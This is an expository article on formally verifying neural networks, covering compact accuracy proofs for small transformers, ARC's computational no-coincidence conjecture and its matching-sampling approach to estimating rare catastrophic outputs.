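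Once m, t and the last number are fixed, each remaining number adds its own term to the sum. The sum for the input 50, 20, 31, 7 is therefore the average of the sums for 50, 20, 20, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7. If the network is right on those two inputs, it is also right on 50, 20, 31, 7.

So the program only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It accounts for order by assuming the worst order and the most harmful position effects. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 7, and 40 choices of the third number pass the check. Then the network is right on all 3 × 40² = 4,800 inputs that end in 7 and contain one 50 and two numbers from those 40.

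There are at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of three numbers, and the computation grows as v³k². This cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, while brute force takes four million times as many. The average bound on accuracy is 95.3%, which is below the true accuracy because the proof makes worst-case assumptions.

The amount of computation saved grows with the length of the input. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave an average accuracy bound of 88.4%.

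### Shorter proofs, weaker bounds

To get below v³, a proof can't go through every combination of three numbers. Gross and colleagues used the fact that small numbers get little attention. The program chooses a gap g, treats all numbers at least g below the largest as a single case, and assumes the most harmful values for them. It counts an input as wrong if any number in it is less than g below the largest but not equal to the largest. With a gap of 5 throughout, only (60/64)⁴, or 77%, of inputs avoid such near ties, so the bound can't exceed 77% however accurate the network is.

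The program also has to bound sums such as f(x, y) + g(y, z) without trying every x, y and z. Minimising the two terms separately allows y to take a different value in each. If f is close to y and g is close to −y, the sum is always near 0, but for y from 0 to 63 the separate minima add up to about −63. Moving the average of f over x into the second term before minimising removes most of this error. This raised the accuracy bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

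The last five rows of the table replace a, D or both by their main pattern plus a bound on the remainder.

| Proof strategy | Cost grows as | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1)kd | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, no averaging step | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |
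| Main pattern of a | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 2¹² | 67.5% |
| Main pattern of D | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 63.3% |
| Main patterns of a and D | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 61.0% |
| Main pattern of a, cheaper remainder bound | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 2¹² | 31.6% |
| Main patterns of a and D, cheaper remainder bound | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 28.3% |

Unexplained dimensionality measures how much a proof leaves to enumeration, by counting the free numbers needed to describe the network's behaviour given the structure the proof assumes. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs only the entries of a few tables, about 2¹⁴ numbers. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which supports the idea that understanding the mechanism makes proofs shorter.

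Shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds, but for a given proof strategy, the bound was tighter when the network matched the explanation more closely. For example, some strategies assume that part of the network has a single main pattern, and they gave tighter bounds on networks where that pattern was more dominant.

At this size, the last five strategies save almost no computation over the subcubic proof and give weaker bounds. They all keep the v²d term because the program still has to multiply out the matrices behind V. Gross and colleagues knew that V copies numbers but had no short explanation of how the weights make it do so.

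### Small errors that multiply

The table a comes from a product of four matrices. In the network studied most closely, the table's main pattern is about 500 times as strong as the next one. Once the main patterns are removed from all four matrices, the remainders look like noise. In the product of these remainders, two entries in the same row differ by at most 1.85. Raising an input number by 1 adds about 7 on the same scale, so the noise has little effect.

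Finding the figure 1.85 requires multiplying the four matrices, which is the work that a shorter proof tries to avoid. Cheaper methods give much larger upper limits:

- multiplying only some of the matrices gives 5.67;
- multiplying the largest factors by which the matrices can stretch a vector gives about 43;
- a row-by-row estimate with no matrix products gives 97;
- multiplying the matrices' overall sizes (the square root of the sum of squared entries) gives 2,732.

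With a limit of 97, a proof can show that the larger of two numbers gets more attention only if they differ by at least 14. Giving up on all closer pairs would cap the accuracy bound at about 40%. The strategies that use this estimate averaged 31.6% and 28.3%.

These limits allow for the case where each matrix stretches exactly the errors the previous one produced. The actual errors mostly don't line up this way, but a proof has to show why they don't. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for this, so the errors could spoil short proofs even when people understand the main mechanism.

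### Equally accurate networks with and without short proofs

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their certificate is a string that assigns each hidden unit a role in a proposed mechanism. The checking program never reports an accuracy higher than the true one, even if the string is wrong.

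The program uses the string to build an idealised network symmetric enough that checking one input checks them all. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones, and counts an input as correct if the ideal network's margin is larger than this bound. For m hidden units and n rearrangements, the amount of computation grows as mn² instead of mn³. Checking took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force.

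Brute force showed an average accuracy of 100%, but the short proofs gave a bound of at least 95% for only 45 of the 100 networks. The bound was 0% for roughly half, and many of those networks did not follow the proposed mechanism. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate while only one has a short proof of the kind researchers know how to write.

An earlier explanation of the same networks gave an accuracy bound of 0% every time. Results like this led Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, to call compact proofs a promising way to judge interpretability research. But a bound of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because the proof may have used needlessly pessimistic estimates.

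Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, tackled a layer of ReLU units, which the networks for the largest number don't have. Their transformers add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had checked what this layer does by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that its 512 units approximate the integral

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

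taken over a full turn. Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each unit supplies one rectangle under the curve, so a standard estimate for such sums bounds the error for all inputs at once, in time proportional to the number of units.

In the main network, this bound was 48–70% of the integral's average size, while the true error was 3–5%. The short proof therefore supports only a weak claim about one layer and does not bound the accuracy of the whole network.

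### Why an accuracy bound is not a safety guarantee

An average lower bound of 95.3% on accuracy allows about 787,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs. Many of these possible errors never occur, but a network with the average accuracy of 99.92% still gets about 13,000 inputs wrong, so no proof can show that it is always right.

A single wrong action by a controller can make the closed loop unsafe. If a policy had a 0.08% chance of choosing a dangerous action at each step, independently of the other steps, it would have a 55% chance of choosing at least one in 1,000 steps. The errors may also cluster. Gross and colleagues' average weights every input equally, but a closed loop might keep returning to the few states where the policy fails.

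Besides bounding the network's average accuracy, the cubic proof identifies groups of inputs on which the network is always right. An engineer could use the network only on those inputs and a slower, trusted method on the rest. When the bound is exactly 100%, as it was for at least one of Wu and colleagues' networks, the short proof rules out every error.

### Attempts on language models

People had to write the general argument behind each of these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this, and tries it on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the model's internal activity at many layers with one shared list of features. The proof follows the error of this description from layer to layer:

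εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + τₗ

Here εₗ bounds the error at layer l, Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply a difference in its input, and τₗ is the new error introduced there. If every K were 10, an error in one layer could be 1,000 times larger three layers later. The method gives informative bounds within single ReLU layers but no informative bound for the whole model.

Much of the new error comes from features that act on the same unit. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total feature input to a unit. An extra training penalty raised that share to 60% with almost no loss in the crosscoder's accuracy. Unlike joint training of a controller and its certificate, adding this penalty changes only the explanation, not the model.

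Other projects handle larger models but prove less. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces the blocks of the language model TinyLlama with simpler versions and combines their errors using a theorem checked in Lean. But it measures those errors on sample text, so the result doesn't cover all inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves statements about attention in the first layer of GPT-2 and in up to four layers of an artificial test model. These statements hold for all inputs close to a given one.

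The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' study, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must account for every possible interaction between a network's parts, including accidental ones, and that a lack of structure is hard to prove. ARC therefore studies heuristic explanations, a weaker substitute for proof that assumes there is no further structure until someone points it out.

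## Random circuits and the conjecture that surprising behaviour has a short explanation

ARC's work on heuristic explanations depends on the belief that a surprising fact about a computation always has a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar principle for mathematics, that an apparently outrageous coincidence always has a reason. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for any digit to be more common. If 3s made up 11% of the digits, Gowers would expect an explanation to exist, though not necessarily a proof.

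In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned this principle into a precise conjecture about circuits. Eric Neyman, a researcher there, published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

### A property that chance almost never produces

A circuit here is a series of small gates that turns one string of bits into another. It is reversible if every gate sends different inputs to different outputs, so that the circuit only rearranges the possible strings. Neyman's circuits work on 3n bits. A circuit C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

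P resembles a safety property. If the input is the starting state and the output is the state at the end of a run, P means that no run from a given set of starting states ends in a forbidden set.

There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. Under a random permutation, each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of going to an output that also ends in n zeros, so we should expect about 2ⁿ violations of P. The probability of none at all is roughly

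(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, that is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Neyman suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate applies one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. For n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, but the chance that a random permutation has P is about 10^(−455,000). If random circuits behaved exactly like random permutations, we would not expect any of them to have P.

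Yet some do. The circuit that flips every bit has P, because it turns the final zeros into ones. A random draw produces this circuit with a probability of at least 10^(−70,000), which is tiny but still vastly larger than the estimate for a random permutation. Circuits with P therefore seem to owe it to their structure and not to luck. (The comparison assumes that typical random circuits behave like random permutations, which researchers believe but have not proved.)

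### What the conjecture claims

The conjecture says that there is a program V that reads a circuit C and a string of advice π, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

- for every circuit C with property P, V accepts some advice of length polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no advice at all.

The advice resembles a certificate, but V may also accept advice for some circuits that lack P. For example, suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, so the expected number of violations there is 1, and the chance of none is 1/e, about 37%. V must accept the 37% of such circuits that have P. If nothing else distinguishes them, it must accept the other 63% too. The advice "this circuit ignores its first n bits" is therefore evidence that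 P may hold, but not a proof.

If V could never accept a circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. For any formula φ on n bits, there is a reversible circuit on three n-bit blocks, x, y and z, that leaves x and y unchanged and flips every bit of z unless x satisfies φ. This circuit has P exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. (Neyman's footnote has "satisfiable", which is a slip.) With an error-free V, every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short proof of unsatisfiability.

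The same construction causes no difficulty when the figure is 99%. All these circuits leave two thirds of their bits unchanged, which random circuits almost never do, so V can accept every one of them without checking anything about φ. ARC's researchers believe that NP and coNP differ, and they see no conflict with the conjecture. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, they explain that V only has to detect some structure that could cause a circuit to have property P. For example, it could accept any circuit whose mix of gates is far from random.

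One candidate for V accepts a circuit if the advice is a compressed description of it, at least eight bits shorter than the circuit's own description, from which V can rebuild the circuit in polynomial time. There are too few such descriptions to cover even 1% of circuits, so this V meets the second condition. It would meet the first if every circuit with P had such a description. If P is rare, every circuit with P can be described briefly by its position in a list of all circuits with P. But compiling that list could take exponential time, so V might not be able to rebuild the circuit from its position in polynomial time.

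### Versions that didn't work

ARC first tried the idea on graphs. Its random graphs have three groups of n points, and each pair of points from different groups is connected with probability about 1/√n. Such a graph has on the order of n^1.5 triangles. ARC proved that if a graph has far more than n^1.75 triangles, there is short advice showing that it isn't random, which a program can check in time proportional to the number of edges. The advice can be a set of weights on the points which shows that the connections between two groups are more concentrated than they would be in a random graph. ARC decided that this setting was too simple to reveal much about the general principle, and moved on to circuits.

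The first version of the conjecture for circuits concerned ordinary circuits with one output bit, and the surprising property was that the output is always 1. This version failed for two reasons. Ordinary gates lose information, so many deep random circuits give the same output for every input, and a constant 1 is therefore not surprising. V also needed no advice, because it could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if the output was always 1.

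In the second version, the circuit has 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property is that the output is never all zeros. Sampling no longer helps, because a typical random function gives all zeros on only one input in 2ⁿ. But deep random circuits still tend to be constant. Reversible gates fix this because they lose no information.

A reader of the post suggested a version for language models, in which the surprising property is a low average error in predicting text. This version has the same weakness as the first, because you can estimate an average from a modest number of samples.

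### Is it true?

There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reported that ARC drew small reversible circuits at random from those with P, and that each had an obvious structure that explained why it had P. He acknowledged that this may not hold for large circuits, where ARC relies mainly on Gowers's intuition.

One critic in the discussion called the general principle almost certainly false. Kurt Gödel showed that some true statements have only extremely long proofs in a given formal system, and the critic expected any fixed system of heuristic reasoning to have similar limits. The critic also cited Stephen Wolfram's view that many facts about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running the programs.

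Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that the principle doesn't cover coincidences we should expect by chance. If each of the 1,024 ten-bit statements has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true for no particular reason. But P is so improbable that we shouldn't expect even one example by chance.

Gödel's result does not give an easy counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose that φ in the construction above checks whether x encodes a proof of a contradiction in mathematics. The resulting circuits have P if mathematics is consistent, and mathematics can't prove its own consistency. But V can still accept these circuits, because they leave most of their bits unchanged. A counterexample would need circuits that have P but look random in every way that short advice could reveal. Nobody has found such circuits or ruled them out. According to ARC, many theoretical computer scientists think the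 conjecture is false.

Refuting the conjecture would also prove that NP and coNP differ, which would be a major theorem, because if NP = coNP, an error-free V exists and the conjecture is true (provided that few random circuits have P). Describing a family of circuits and proving that they all have P would not refute the conjecture, because that proof could serve as the advice. Neyman pointed out that an indirect refutation is still possible. ARC suspects that the conjecture is unprovable even if true, because a proof would have to rule out the possibility that some circuit has P by chance.

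In March 2025 another reader showed that, under an extra assumption, the 99% can be replaced by any percentage below 100, counting only circuits without P. "V accepts C by mistake" is a statement in NP, so a program can translate C into another circuit, C′, that lacks P exactly when the statement is true. A stricter verifier then requires acceptable advice for both C and C′. If C has P, so does C′, and both pass. If V accepts C by mistake, C′ lacks P and passes only if V accepts it by mistake too. The extra assumption is that V correctly rejects C′ in at least a fixed fraction δ of these cases, so each round of the argument removes at least that fraction of the remaining mistakes.

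The running time grows quickly. With δ = 1%, cutting the mistakes from 1% of circuits to 0.1% takes 230 rounds. If each translation squares the size of the circuit, the bound on the running time is raised to the power 2²³⁰, which is still polynomial but far too large to be practical. If the running time grew slowly enough, the method could remove every mistake, and the conjecture would then imply NP = coNP. ARC thought it unlikely that anyone could show this easily. The reader who proved the result leaned towards thinking the conjecture false.

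The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had not worked directly on the conjecture for some time when Neyman published it. ARC's list of later posts contains no proof, refutation or revised version.

### From circuits to trained policies

A quadrotor controller with random weights will almost always crash. If a trained one stays in the air from every starting state, Gowers's principle suggests that its weights have some structure that explains why, and the conjecture suggests that the explanation is short. "Short" means that its length is polynomial in the size of the network. ARC suspects that a length roughly proportional to the network's size is enough, but does not expect people to be able to read the explanation.

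Even so, the explanation might not rule out rare failures. A policy that crashes from one starting state in a trillion is almost as surprising as one that never crashes, and V might accept the same advice for both. The principle also does not guarantee an explanation when good behaviour is unsurprising. If a plant is stable without control and the motor is weak, many random policies are safe, and a particular one may be safe for no further reason.

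The explanation could also be impossible to find in practice. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers believe obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. A scrambled safe policy would still have a short explanation, made up of the original program, the reason it is safe and the random choices used in the scrambling. V could check this explanation by repeating the scrambling and comparing the results, but someone with only the finished weights could not recover any of it. ARC therefore wants to record structure as it forms during training.

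Applying the conjecture to policies is an extrapolation, because the conjecture concerns reversible circuits with random gates, whereas training selects a network's weights for performance. ARC treats the conjecture as a test of its general belief and has said that it might change direction if the conjecture is refuted.

### Matching random sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. Suppose we want to estimate a network's average output over random inputs, where an output of 1 might mean a catastrophe and 0 no catastrophe. We would usually run the network on 1/ε² random inputs and average the results, which gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. According to the principle, every network has an explanation, at most proportional in length to the network,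 that lets an estimator match this accuracy in about the same time without relying on samples.

This has a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC's final version closes it by giving the network a second input, the context. The estimator must predict the average output for a randomly chosen context, and its error, averaged over contexts, must match that of sampling. The explanation can't depend on the context, and there are usually too many contexts for it to list all the answers.

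ARC calls such an estimator mechanistic, a term it has not formally defined. The main rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, the circuit

(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)

outputs 1 for an eighth of all inputs. An estimator that treats the two brackets as independent gets 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Advice that x₂ appears in both brackets corrects the estimate without running the circuit at all.

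The hope is that structure will reveal failures too rare for sampling to find. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probabilities of the three conditions separately takes about three million. But the estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of catastrophe would be a trillion times higher.

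In another version of the principle, a second program monitors the training and writes the explanation, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. ARC does not require the estimator to check the explanation, so it would have to come from a process that engineers trust. A safety certificate works even if its author is mistaken or dishonest, because the checker rejects false certificates.

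### Results so far

ARC's largest published result concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with n units in each layer and random inputs that follow a bell curve. Its method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of each layer's values from that of the layer before. It describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first two orders are the means and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more orders gives a more accurate estimate but takes longer.

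For a fixed number of layers, the method provably reaches a mean squared error on the order of ε² in time on the order of n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, requires ε² to be at most on the order of 1/n², and averages the error over random weights. In tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

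Depth is a weakness. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that when the method tracks cumulants up to order K, the squared error relative to the output's variance is at most a constant times

(L/n)ᴷ

for L hidden layers. With n = 256 and K = 3, going from four layers to 32 makes this bound 512 times larger.

A public contest in 2026 tested this weakness. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* asked entrants to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks by any method within a computing budget. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 units each. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods were mostly variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey written with the help of a language model, reports that a new cumulant-based method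 still had about eight times the error of sampling with carefully chosen inputs.

For Phase 2, the organisers switched to 1,024 units and 16 layers to make cumulant methods more competitive. That returns L/n to 1/64, its value in the four-layer tests. One participant reported that an estimator based on third and fourth cumulants came within about 25% of the lowest errors on the public leaderboard in September, though it used more computation than the leading entries. Submissions closed on 17 October.

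These results don't test the part of the principle that matters most for trained policies, because a network with random weights has no learned structure and so the estimator needs no explanation. By late 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained, but had not solved even that case. According to its 2026 overview, ARC had not yet fully understood a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use structure that someone points out. The overview's author wrote that continued failure on such problems would be "a huge red flag".
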